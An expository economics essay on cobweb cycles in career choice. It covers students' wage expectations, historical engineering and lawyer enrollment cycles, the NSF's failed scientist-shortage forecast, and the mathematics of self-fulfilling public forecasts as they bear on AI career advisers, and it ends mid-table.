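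Correcting forecasts cautiously helps, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Poitras reports that when Nerlove applied the model to American crops from 1909 to 1932, cotton and corn appeared stable but wheat did not. For occupations, the timing of corrections also matters. The calculation above allows one correction every four years, after each group's results are in. An adviser that corrected half the error every year would raise its forecast from $80,000 to $89,400 by the fourth year of the shortage, before anyone who followed its first forecast had graduated. Its forecasts would soon be almost as naive as assuming that the current wage will last.

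The cycle disappears if people foresee the equilibrium. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that people's expectations are *rational*, meaning that on average they match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the example, students would understand that a wage of $90,000 will attract so many people that it will fall. The only wage they can all expect and then receive is $80,000, which is the fixed point of this market. If they expect it, 15,000 enter, and the wage returns to equilibrium as soon as the first of them graduate. Surprises can still cause shortages and gluts, but students' forecasts no longer do.

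Muth argued that if theory could predict prices much better than firms did, somebody would profit from the difference, for example by selling forecasts to the firms, until the difference disappeared. He therefore didn't need to assume that everybody solves equations. This argument is weaker for careers. A farmer plants every year and can learn from last year's loss, while a student usually chooses a first occupation once. Engineers' labor also can't be stored, whereas speculators can smooth grain prices by buying in a glut and storing the grain for the next shortage.

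Muth also allowed for individual errors. These have little effect on the market as long as they aren't strongly correlated, because people who expect too much offset those who expect too little. A popular adviser could give many people the same error, so that their errors no longer offset each other, even if the adviser is more accurate than most of them were on their own.

Muth's theory implies that a public forecast will have no substantial effect unless it contains inside information, because people already expect what the forecaster would tell them. So an adviser can help only to the extent that people's expectations aren't rational. This leaves open what happens when some people follow the adviser's forecast and others keep their own.

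### Are students' expectations naive?

Muth had evidence against naive expectations in farming and business. If they were common, high forecasts would tend to precede low prices, as in the example, but surveys found that forecasts and outcomes usually moved in the same direction. Naive expectations would also produce a price peak every two production periods, but for many commodities the peaks were more than three periods apart. Muth warned against reading too much into these cycle lengths, since random shocks can produce fairly regular cycles on their own. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) still considered it unsettled whether price cycles come mainly from systematic forecasting errors or from accumulated shocks.

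Students may be more naive than farmers. In *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle*, Leibing (2026) studied more than six million Germans who left school qualified for university between 1995 and 2018. When a state's unemployment rate was one percentage point above its long-term trend in their final school year, the share who enrolled in higher education was 2.1 percentage points lower. In surveys, students were more pessimistic about the prospects of university graduates during downturns, while their view of apprenticeships hardly changed. Yet other research finds that graduates are less vulnerable to recessions. Leibing concludes that students extrapolated from current conditions instead of looking ahead.

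Leibing's findings support the psychology behind the cobweb model better than the model, which describes how the wage in one occupation affects the number of people who enter it. Leibing measured unemployment and the choice between broad types of education. Studies in the United States usually find that college enrollment rises in downturns, partly because fewer people would have to give up a job to enroll.

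Laboratory experiments allow a more direct test, including of AI models. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes repeated an earlier experiment with language models in place of people. Six forecasters predicted a price in each of 50 rounds and earned more if they were accurate. In one version, a higher average forecast lowered the price, as in a cobweb market, and bd was about 0.95. People usually reached equilibrium within 10 rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25, with prices swinging above and below equilibrium on the way.

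If everyone had been purely naive, a gap would have taken about 14 rounds to halve, so the people were learning to forecast better than that. The models' forecasts mostly followed the last price and differed less from one another than people's did. The experiment dates from spring 2024, and newer models may do better. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that when every trader in a simulated market is the same frontier model, prices fit rational expectations well, although markets that mix models can be hard to predict. Those were asset markets, in which expecting a higher price tends to raise it, so the result may not apply to occupations.

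Even the human result is less reassuring for careers than it looks, because ten rounds of four-year training take 40 years. The laboratory participants also saw the result of each forecast before making the next, whereas new students have to learn from the mistakes of people they may never have met.

### Where occupations differ from crops

The straight lines in the example can eventually give impossible results. With d at 0.3, the wage would fall below $30,000 after 36 years, and the equation would then give a negative number of entrants. According to Poitras, the economist Norman Buchanan argued in 1939 that producers couldn't sustain growing cycles because their losses would exceed their profits. In an occupation, people would leave or colleges would close courses before the swings became that extreme.

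Workers also stay on the market much longer than potatoes. If 15,000 people enter an occupation every year and work for 40 years, it has 600,000 workers. Four classes of 17,000 instead of 15,000 add 8,000 workers, an increase of only 1.3 percent. If employers can use new and experienced workers interchangeably, the wage would then fall much less than in the example. The model fits better where graduates compete mainly with each other for starting jobs. Because the extra workers remain after the next small class arrives, a mild glut could last a long time.

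People who change occupation make the swings smaller. In a shortage, trained engineers may return from other jobs or postpone retirement, and in a glut some leave the field. Immigration can have a similar effect. The National Academy of Engineering notes that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to bring in engineers with about a year's delay, which makes the cycles faster and the wage changes smaller. This effect depends on immigration rules and is weaker in occupations that require a local license.

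Finally, the model assumes that the wage falls until every graduate finds work. Pay scales and long contracts can prevent this. If the wage stayed at $90,000 when 17,000 people graduated, employers would hire only 12,500 of them. The glut would leave the other 4,500 unemployed or in jobs that don't need their training. An adviser that based its recommendations only on wages would keep recommending the occupation, even though more than a quarter of each graduating class couldn't find work in it.

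## Did engineers and lawyers go through such cycles?

Enrollment in American engineering programs boomed three times between 1950 and 1986. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, assembled yearly figures for full-time first-year students, with these turning points:

| Year | First-year engineering students | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 30,100 | Low |
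| 1957 | 78,757 | High |
| 1962 | 64,707 | Low |
| 1965 | 79,872 | High |
| 1973 | 51,925 | Low |
| 1982 | 115,303 | High |

Changes in the population don't explain the swings. More than nine in ten engineering students were men, and the number of 18-year-old men was growing during the slump of the early 1970s. That number began to fall in 1980, two years before enrollment peaked. The labor economist Richard Freeman thought engineers were going through a cobweb cycle.

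### Freeman's model of engineers

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used data from 1948 to 1972 to estimate how students and employers react to each other. Syverson sets the model out in two equations, which in words are:

enrollment = a₁ × engineers' starting salary − a₂ × pay in other professions + a₃ × last year's enrollment

starting salary = −c₀ × new engineering graduates + c₁ × research and development spending + c₂ × output of durable goods

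In the first equation, students respond to this year's salary, as they would under naive expectations. In the second, employers pay more when there is more research to do or more machinery to design, and less when many engineers have just graduated. Students attracted by a high salary appear in the second equation as graduates four or five years later.

Syverson rebuilt the data for the same years and got nearly the same results as Freeman. An attempt to reproduce an earlier version of the model, for 1948 to 1967, went less well, which Syverson attributes partly to poor records from the years just after the war. Syverson then extended the 1976 model to 1986 and merged the two equations into one:

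| A 1 percent rise in | Changes first-year enrollment by |
|---|---|
| Engineering graduates the year before | −0.26 percent |
| Research and development spending | +0.35 percent |
| Output of durable goods | +0.26 percent |
| Pay of other young male graduates | −1.21 percent |
| First-year enrollment one year earlier | +0.90 percent |
| First-year enrollment two years earlier | −0.43 percent |

The merged equation replaces engineers' own starting salary with the factors that determine it, but the response to other graduates' pay gives an idea of how strongly students react. A 1 percent rise in other graduates' pay immediately lowers engineering enrollment by 1.21 percent. Because each year's enrollment affects the next, a lasting rise eventually lowers it by about 2.3 percent in total, if graduating classes stay the same size. If students care only about how engineers' pay compares with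 other pay, a lasting 1 percent raise for engineers would attract about 2.3 percent more of them. This is within the range of 2 to 3 that *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* gives for specific professions.

The merged equation also implies how long the cycle lasts. If a fixed share of each class graduates four or five years after enrolling, one disturbance causes cycles of about 9 to 11 years, each with swings a little less than half as large as the last. The actual lows were 12 and 11 years apart, close to that range, but the highs were 8 and 17 years apart.

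If waves shrink this fast, a disturbance in 1950 would have lost about four-fifths of its force by 1970. Something must have kept disturbing the market, and research spending is the obvious candidate. Adjusted for inflation, it rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. The federal government, which paid for about half of it, made cuts in the mid-1960s, and total spending fell in the early 1970s. First-year engineering enrollment fell by 30 percent between 1969 and 1973. Spending and enrollment later recovered, with defense accounting for nearly all of the increase in federal research spending. So even in Freeman's framework, the booms and slumps were partly delayed effects of earlier classes and partly responses to new changes in demand.

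Syverson's version predicted enrollment well when it had the right figures for demand. Using estimates from data up to 1984, it predicted 103,059 first-year students for 1985 and 96,067 for 1986. The actual numbers were 103,225 and 99,238. For later years, Syverson had to guess how research spending, production and other graduates' pay would grow. Changing only the guess about other graduates' pay produced forecasts for 2000 that ranged from about 75,000 to 190,000 first-year students. A model that describes four decades of student behavior can therefore still be of little use to someone deciding whether to become an engineer, because the answer depends on budgets that nobody has set yet.

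### Lawyers, physicists and technical students

Freeman had already applied the idea to lawyers in *Legal Cobwebs* (1975) and to physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). Physicists had been through a boom and a slump. In *Physics manpower* (1980), Alpher, Fiske and Porter describe a generation used to "automatic careers", whose greatest problem was choosing among attractive offers. That changed when research money became tight around 1970. But a slump that begins with a funding cut would hurt physicists however carefully they had chosen their careers.

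The evidence for a cobweb cycle is weaker for lawyers than for engineers. *The Market for Lawyers* (Pashigian, 1977) assumed that first-year law students don't systematically over- or underestimate their future earnings. According to Syverson's summary, Pashigian found that demand for lawyers depended mainly on the size of the economy, and that the number of lawyers adjusted to it very slowly, partly because law schools take time to add places. He concluded that the adjustment was too slow to produce a cobweb cycle. The number of new lawyers also fluctuated much less than the number of new engineers. Limiting training places probably helps to steady a profession's wages, but it shifts the crowding from the job market to admissions.

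Smith, Seaman and Adamov (2021), in *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians*, review several decades of similar research. In support of Freeman, they cite a 1979 study of American physicians and a 1996 study by Borghans and colleagues, which found that the cobweb model described Dutch technical students' choices well. They also cite Long and colleagues (2015), who found that the majors students completed were most strongly related to wages three years earlier, when the students were freshmen.

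Other researchers found that students look ahead. Berger reported in 1988 that students tend to choose majors whose predicted career earnings are rising relative to those in other fields, rather than relying on starting salaries alone. Zarkin concluded in 1985 that prospective teachers take future conditions into account, and Siow's 1984 study of occupational choice also supported rational expectations. Smith and colleagues are wary of Siow's and Zarkin's studies, noting that Connelly criticized many of Siow's findings in 1989 and that Zarkin relied heavily on theory. Zarkin's model also fitted elementary school teachers better than secondary school teachers.

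Smith and colleagues' own study of veterinarians falls between the camps. They related first-year veterinary enrollment to starting salaries and the number of graduates three years earlier, using pet food sales as a measure of demand. Pay, demand and supply were all associated with enrollment, and the researchers think students weigh them together. The results don't show how good students' forecasts are, since a student who considers all three may still assume that none will change.

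### Students who look ahead

In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) agree with Freeman that engineering enrollment responds strongly to career prospects, but disagree with him about how students judge those prospects. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter in a 2000 report on forecasting the scientific workforce, describes an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's model.

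In this model, wages depend on demand and on the total number of engineers, including those who graduated long ago. That total changes each year as engineers enter and leave. Students compare engineering with other professions by the *present value* of the wages they expect, which is the sum of future pay with later years counted for less, so they have to consider how many engineers there will be when they graduate.

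In Ryoo and Rosen's model, when engineering schools are already full, prospective students expect more competition, so fewer of them choose engineering even if starting salaries are still high, which makes the later glut smaller.

Ryoo and Rosen tested several rules for how students form wage expectations. In one, students looked only at current wages, which produces the cobweb. In others, they used past wages, the wages engineers later earned, or a mix of the two. They concluded that students were looking ahead and that enrollment should therefore be less volatile than in a cobweb market. The 2004 article gives only a cautious account of how far ahead students look, reporting that a model in which they use "some forward-looking elements" fits reasonably well.

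Students who look ahead can still go through a boom and a slump, so a glut alone doesn't show that they were naive. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006) applied a model with rational expectations to scientists and engineers in Canada and worked out the effect of a one-time rise in research spending. In the model, the number of science graduates first rose and then fell below its normal level for a long time, because the extra graduates were still in the market.

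### How to tell the two apart

The two readings differ about whether students could have predicted their disappointing pay. If students naively expect high pay to last, the classes that enroll when pay is unusually high will tend to earn unusually little, and someone with the enrollment figures could have warned them. If students look ahead, only unexpected changes will disappoint them. An engineer who enrolled in 1966 and graduated into the slump of the early 1970s may have made a sensible choice and then been hurt by unexpected federal budget cuts.

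New students who look only at salaries should ignore the size of classes still in college, because those classes haven't affected salaries yet. In Syverson's estimates, a large class two years ahead lowers enrollment, as Ryoo and Rosen would expect. But a large class one year ahead raises it, and Syverson treats the two effects together as a kind of moving average of past enrollment. The two effects might reflect foresight, or just a fashion for engineering that builds up and then fades.

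The wage evidence is also ambiguous. Long and colleagues found that students respond to wages in their freshman year. These students aren't necessarily naive, because current wages are a reasonable guide to later ones if high demand usually lasts. But lasting demand also makes foresight difficult to prove. If a research boom raises salaries for ten years, students who look only at current salaries will enroll in large numbers and earn good salaries later, so they will appear to have predicted those later salaries.

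Ryoo and Rosen's account explains the engineering cycles somewhat better than the cobweb rule does. They compared the two on the same data, and their account fits the irregular timing of swings that followed research and defense budgets. This doesn't show that students forecast well, and the evidence from other occupations is mixed. Later economists often stress what the two accounts share. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Kuehn and Salzman (2018) cite both for the view that slow training makes engineers' wages and numbers cycle, unlike those in most labor markets.

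The difference matters to an adviser because, under Muth's theory, students with rational expectations have little to learn from a forecast. Ryoo and Rosen similarly thought it a mistake for government to subsidize the training of engineers ahead of demand unless policymakers know more about the future than students and employers do. In the late 1980s, officials at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) believed they knew more.

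### The shortage that never came

In April 1987, the NSF's policy analysts sent a study called *The Science and Engineering Pipeline* to more than 2,000 people. The study projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, according to testimony from Congress's audit office (Wells, 1992, *NSF Review*). A variant of the figure, 675,000, became famous.

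*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) explains how the analyst Peter House calculated the shortfall. House started from the falling number of college-age Americans and assumed that the share earning science and engineering degrees would stay at its usual 4 to 5 percent. He then used the record number of graduates in 1984–86 as a stand-in for future demand. The shortfall was therefore the gap between that record and the lower number of graduates he projected, with no estimate of how many scientists employers would want or what they would pay. Syverson's figures also undermine the assumption of a fixed share, because the proportion of freshmen choosing engineering had varied at least as much as the population had.

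Other forecasters predicted a shortage of people with doctorates. Ehrenberg's *Academic Labor Supply* describes a 1989 book by Bowen and Sosa that made the front page of The New York Times. Bowen and Sosa warned that by the late 1990s there might be only seven candidates for every ten faculty posts in the humanities and social sciences. An NSF staff report projected a shortage of science and engineering doctorates starting in 1994.

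In 1992, experts told a congressional subcommittee that the predicted shortage of scientists and engineers "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports House's defense that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never a forecast. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) lists what the NSF's models missed: a deep recession, cuts in defense spending after the Cold War, and a law that let professors retire later. The models also left out market adjustments such as changes in wages, immigration and moves between fields. Many young people who had entered graduate school expecting a good job market were "sorely disappointed".

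### Did the forecast change enrollment?

Politicians and officials clearly used the number. Mervis found it in a 1990 law, as a key justification for more federal spending on science education. House and a colleague wrote that it had helped justify doubling the NSF's budget, and that part of the new money went to producing PhDs faster. Both writers had an interest in claiming credit, but President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, agreed that the forecast had helped the NSF's case.

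Bromley also feared that the forecast would mislead students. "The smart ones see these numbers and go where there are projected shortages," he told Mervis, adding that this could cause dangerous oscillations. This is the cobweb argument, except that students respond to a public forecast instead of the current wage. Bromley gave no figures to support it.

Kreeger, a science journalist, reports that American universities awarded 27,230 science and engineering doctorates in 1996, up 37 percent from 19,894 in 1987, partly because more students had been entering graduate school since the late 1980s. The timing fits Bromley's fear, but the forecast may not have caused the growth. Many of the new students came from abroad, and people who finished in the early 1990s had mostly started before the forecast appeared. Universities also hire graduate students to work on funded research, so they add places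 when research money grows, whether or not there will be jobs afterward.

That last explanation might involve the forecast. If the predicted shortage helped to win research money, and the money paid for more graduate students, the forecast could have increased the number of PhDs even if no student had heard of it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, or the direct effect on students' choices. House's team refused to break the projection down by field because the numbers were too weak. This makes both effects harder to measure, since researchers can't compare enrollment in a field with a predicted shortage to enrollment in a similar field without one.

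Students seemed to notice when the job market worsened. The American Institute of Physics reported that the number of first-year graduate students in physics departments that award doctorates fell by about 20 percent between 1992 and 1995. The forecast of a shortage was still fairly recent, but bad news about actual jobs may have influenced them more.

The forecast clearly failed, but it is not clear that it defeated itself, because the recession and the defense cuts would have hurt graduates even if enrollment had stayed the same. In *The Numbers Game and Graduate Education*, Richard Atkinson looks back on a similar forecast, published in 1990, and points out that it did not project a significant shortfall of PhDs until the late 1990s. Students who took "shortage" to mean that jobs would be waiting in 1993 had therefore misread the forecast.

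### A long record of predicted shortages

The NSF's forecast differed from others mainly in being better known. Kuehn and Salzman trace fears of an engineer shortage, which peaked after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, to 1945. They note that economists who looked at wages and employment found little evidence of a shortage. The National Research Council concluded in 2000 that, after repeated attempts since the 1950s, "accurate forecasts have not been produced".

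Claims of a shortage continued in the late 1990s, when technology companies lobbied over unfilled jobs and won a tripling of skilled-worker visas (Teitelbaum, 2007). The increase took effect in 2001, just as the industry slumped. In 2011, President Obama called for 10,000 more engineers a year. The magazine ASEE Prism contrasted his call with a Georgetown University study, which found that engineers' and technicians' wages had grown by 18 percent in 30 years, compared with 54 percent for managers and professionals. Engineering schools were expanding anyway, and Texas A&M planned to grow from 11,000 engineering students to 25,000 by 2025.

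These forecasts often came from people who stood to gain from them. Employers benefit from a larger supply of engineers, and universities and science agencies benefit from larger budgets. The National Research Council's committee wanted forecasters to have no stake in how people respond to the forecasts. In its *Summary and Recommendations*, it advised the NSF to stop issuing official forecasts and not to endorse "gap" models, which project supply and demand separately and subtract one from the other.

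### From official forecasts to AI advisers

An AI adviser could easily repeat the gap-model mistake. If it compares projected job openings with projected graduates and reports a shortage, it leaves out the wages, immigration and career changes that would help close the gap, as well as the students who will enroll because of its advice. It may also pick up shortage claims from decades of press releases and news reports without economists' doubts about them. The NSF's study carried a disclaimer that it wasn't official policy, but Congress still wrote the number into law.

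Students would probably also respond to forecasts about as strongly as they did to actual pay. Suppose an adviser persuades 30 percent of potential students that engineers' pay, relative to other pay, will be 10 percent higher than they had thought. If those students react as strongly as Syverson's estimates imply, enrollment would rise by roughly 7 percent. But the estimates describe how students reacted to real changes in pay, when more than nine in ten engineering students were men and nobody could ask a chatbot. None of these studies measured how students react to a forecast, which students may trust less than salaries people already earn.

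The NSF case is a poor guide to how large an effect an AI adviser might have. The NSF's forecast covered all of natural science and engineering, and most students who heard of it did so secondhand. Even if the forecast didn't affect enrollment, an adviser's more specific recommendations might.

An adviser could also have better information than the NSF did. The National Academies' chapter on Ryoo and Rosen's work notes that turning points in demand show up in the data only years after they happen. Enrollment is easier to observe, so an adviser with current figures could warn students about large classes that haven't graduated yet. If students already partly account for those classes, the warning would help less than the cobweb model suggests. It also wouldn't prepare them for a sudden cut in research spending, which can't be predicted from enrollment.

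## Can a forecast be right once people act on it?

If an adviser warns that engineers' pay will fall because too many people are enrolling, some students will choose another subject, and pay may not fall. Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting") that every economic forecast has this problem if enough people hear and trust it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought the same of predictions about society in general, but not of predictions about nature.

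Morgenstern wrote the book while he was at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service tried to forecast the business cycle from regular patterns in three curves. He also objected that the economy was too complex to have such patterns, according to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019). Better data and models might answer that objection, but his objection about publication applies even to a forecaster with a perfect model.

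In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises argues that if people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, so the boom will end early. Publishing a date that would otherwise have been right may therefore make it wrong, though some other date might still be right after people act on it.

### The reply of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect the outcome because nobody acts on them, from public predictions, which can. Using prices as examples, they asked when a public prediction would still come true. Also in 1954, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls, which can draw voters toward the candidate who is ahead or the one who is behind.

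Suppose that a candidate would win 56 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each percentage point above 50 in a published poll lowers the candidate's share by half a point. If a pollster publishes 56 percent, the forecast will be wrong, because the candidate will get 53. A published forecast of 54 percent will be right, because it lowers the candidate's share by two points, from 56 to 54.

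Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one forecast will come true after it is published if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the forecast, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof is short when there is only one number to predict, such as the share of applicants who get into a course. That share must be between 0 and 100 percent, so it can't be lower than a forecast of 0 percent or higher than a forecast of 100 percent. If the adviser gradually raised the published forecast from 0 to 100 percent, the actual share would start at or above the forecast and end at or below it. Since the share never jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere along the way.

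Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

An adviser usually makes forecasts for many courses at once, and changing the forecast for one course can send applicants to another. The result still holds, because the 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that covers any number of quantities. If all the outcomes vary continuously with the forecasts, there is at least one set of forecasts that all come true.

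The theorem doesn't guarantee that a correct forecast will be useful, or that there will be only one. In Mises's example, if people always sell before the date predicted for the end of a boom, the only forecast that can come true is that the boom is ending now. The theorem also doesn't apply to every model of the economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy with uncertainty and many linked markets, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

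### When no correct forecast exists

A yes-or-no forecast can't change gradually, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Suppose the college in the earlier example, which has 100 places on its course, can announce only that the course will be crowded or that it will be uncrowded. If it announces "uncrowded", 320 people apply, and if it announces "crowded", only 40 do, so either announcement will be false. Yet the same college could correctly forecast that 50 percent of applicants would get in, because a percentage can discourage some people without discouraging nearly all of them. Labels such as "safety choice" and "shortage occupation" have the same weakness, so an adviser may find that no label is true even though a number would be.

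Numbers don't help, however, if people treat them only as labels for "high" or "low". Suppose 320 people apply if the published chance of admission is 60 percent or more, and 125 apply if it is lower. Any forecast of 60 percent or more then leads to an admission rate of 31 percent, and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 80 percent, so no single number can be correct.

The adviser could still make its forecasts very nearly right by giving people slightly different numbers. If it tells 21 percent of them that their chance is 60 percent, and tells everyone else 59 percent, about 167 people apply and 60 percent of the applicants get in. Both forecasts are then right to within about a percentage point. But this is hard to justify to the people who got the lower number, because many of them will stay away over a one-point difference that the adviser assigned at random.

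Strictly speaking, admission rates always move in small jumps, because people come in whole numbers, but this hardly matters for a large course.

### When only some people follow the forecast

In the wage example with the higher responsiveness, students' naive expectations made the wage fall from $90,000 to $68,000. A forecaster who understood this market could have correctly predicted $68,000 in private. But publishing that figure could have caused the kind of failure Morgenstern had in mind. If everyone had believed it, so few people would have entered that the wage would have risen to $94,400.

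To find a forecast that does come true, the adviser has to allow for its own influence. The derivation below is original to this example, not a published result about careers. Let α be the follower share, and assume that everyone else expects today's wage to last. Let x be the gap between today's wage and the equilibrium wage of $80,000, and let z be the gap between the forecast and the equilibrium, both in thousands of dollars. The average gap that people expect is

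αz + (1 − α)x

In this market, the actual wage ends up on the other side of equilibrium, bd times as far away as people expected on average, where b is the slope of demand and d is responsiveness. So

actual gap = −bd × [αz + (1 − α)x]

The forecast comes true if the actual gap is also z. Solving for z gives

z = −bd(1 − α)x / (1 + αbd)

Here b is 4 and d is 0.3, so bd is 1.2, and x is 10. If half of choosers follow the adviser, z is −6 divided by 1.6, or −3.75, so the adviser should publish a wage of $76,250. Those who follow the adviser then expect $76,250 and the rest expect $90,000, so the average expectation is $83,125. At that average, about 15,940 people a year enter, and employers pay them $76,250, as forecast.

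The table shows the correct forecast for other follower shares, and the correct forecast for the training period after that if the share stays the same:

| Follower share | Next period's wage | Wage in the period after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68,000 | $94,400 |
| 5% | $69,250 | $91,550 |
| 10% | $70,350 | $89,300 |
| 25% | $73,100 | $84,800 |
| 50% | $76,250 | $81,400 |
| 100% | $80,000 | $80,000 |

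People who ignore the adviser also benefit from it. When half of people follow its forecast, the others still expect $90,000 and are disappointed, but they earn $8,250 more than they would have if nobody had followed the forecast.

Each training period multiplies the gap by bd(1 − α) / (1 + αbd) and reverses its direction. The swings shrink if this fraction is below 1, which simplifies to

bd(1 − 2α) < 1

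In the example, the market settles once α passes one twelfth, or about 8 percent. This small share of followers is enough because the market was only slightly unstable to begin with. If the elasticity of supply were 2 to 3, the range cited earlier for specific professions, α would have to pass about 17 to 28 percent. Once α reaches one half, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the market settles however strongly people respond to wages.

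*Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) describes a model of farm markets that gives the same condition. In this model, taken from *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997), some producers forecast the price perfectly and the rest expect the last price to continue. The number who use the better forecast depends on recent profits, because producers compare the two methods and most choose the one that has been more profitable.

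If the perfect forecast is free, it never earns less than the naive one, so at least half of producers use it, which is the share that guarantees prices will settle. If the forecast costs money, producers stop buying it when prices are stable, because today's price is then almost as good a guide. The price swings then return. When the naive producers' losses become large enough, they start buying the forecast again, and prices settle. If producers switch methods readily, this cycle can produce irregular, chaotic prices.

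AI advice on careers is often free, which makes the first case more likely. But following it takes some effort and trust, and students might not bother during a calm decade, when current wages have been a good guide to future ones.

### What the adviser would have to know

The adviser needs to know b, d, α and the equilibrium wage to calculate $76,250. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster also needs to know the entire reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast could therefore exist without anyone finding it. In the wage example, partial belief has the same effect as a smaller follower share. If everyone moves their expectation halfway from today's wage to the forecast, as many people enter as when half of choosers believe the forecast completely.

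In this example, a wrong estimate of the follower share matters more than a wrong estimate of responsiveness, d. Suppose the adviser publishes $76,250 because it estimates that half of choosers will follow. If only 20 percent do, the wage will be $71,300. If 80 percent do, it will be $81,200. Either way the forecast misses by about $5,000. If d is really 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.3, the forecast misses by only $1,250. The surveys of AI use don't measure the follower share.

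When a large share of people follow the adviser, the market is steadier if the forecast is correct, but mistakes are more serious. If everyone follows the adviser and it publishes $85,000 instead of the correct $80,000, the additional entrants push the wage down to $74,000, so a $5,000 error in the calculation leaves the forecast $11,000 too high. If only 10 percent of choosers followed, the same error would lower the wage by $600 instead of $6,000.

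Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, added public forecasts to the cobweb model. According to Palacio-Vera, the price settles through shrinking swings if forecasts are perfect and the market meets certain stability conditions, but it never reaches equilibrium if forecasts are imperfect. It might still get close. In the example, if half of choosers followed an adviser whose published wage forecasts were always $2,000 too high, the wage would settle about $870 below equilibrium.

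Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about forecasters who don't know how far people believe them. In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If a large enough share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. Choosing an occupation for its pay mostly rewards acting like a hermit, because each entrant earns more if others stay away. But the result depends on people revising their expectations after mistakes over repeated rounds, which most students don't get.

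### Finding a forecast by trial and error

The 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists, but they didn't explain how to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate forecasts without knowing the reaction function in advance. "Accurate" here means *calibrated*, so that among people who are told they have a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent succeed. The result also holds for *multicalibration*, a stronger standard that requires calibration within many groups, such as applicants from rural schools.

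The forecaster makes a forecast for one person, observes what happens and uses the error to choose the next forecast. Perdomo describes an algorithm, K29, that can do this. For every number it could publish, K29 adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases in which the person was similar to the current one and the forecast was close to that number. The total is positive if its forecasts in similar cases were too low and negative if they were too high. K29 then publishes the number for which the total is zero.

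Such a number may not exist. If the total is positive even for a forecast of 100 percent, K29 publishes 100 percent, and if it is negative even for a forecast of 0 percent, K29 publishes 0 percent. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 percent and negative at 100 percent, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The argument is the same as for the pencil line in the square, but the line now represents the algorithm's own record of errors. The algorithm's designers can make that record continuous, so it still works even if people's reactions jump. Perdomo's example of such a jump is school counselors who give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance is below a cutoff.

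Choosing a total of zero keeps errors from accumulating in one direction. This holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the worst outcome for the forecaster, so it also holds for people who are only reacting to what they hear. The average error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. After training, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules it used and picks one at random for each new person.

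So even self-defeating reactions can't rule out calibrated forecasts in the situations Perdomo studied. But Perdomo assumed that each person's outcome depends only on their own characteristics and the forecast they receive. This assumption fits a patient who takes more care after a warning, or a student who gives up after hearing bad odds, but not a course with 100 places, where an applicant's chance depends on what the adviser told everyone else.

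An adviser could avoid this problem by treating the whole course as a single case and forecasting its admission rate once a year. The guarantee for the training stage would still apply, because it makes no assumption about what causes the outcomes. But the adviser would get only one outcome a year to learn from, and with wage forecasts it would wait years for the first one.

### Calibrated but useless

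Perdomo also showed that a calibrated forecast can be as bad as possible by another measure of accuracy. In a simple example, everyone has the same characteristics and either succeeds or fails. The true chance of success turns out to be one percentage point higher than the published forecast if that forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50 percent, so no single forecast is exactly right. Now suppose the forecaster picks at random between 50 percent and 50.1 percent. Of the people who hear 50 percent, 51 percent succeed, and of those who hear 50.1 percent, 49.1 percent succeed. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05 percent. As the two forecasts move closer together, even a test that allows for small differences between forecasts can't detect the errors if it treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

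Now imagine that the outcome is whether a student completes a course, and that an adviser gives forecasts to 1,000 students. The table compares the calibrated forecast with two extreme ones. It measures accuracy by *squared error*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where completing the course counts as 1 and dropping out counts as 0:

| Forecast | Students who complete | Average squared error |
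|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.01 |
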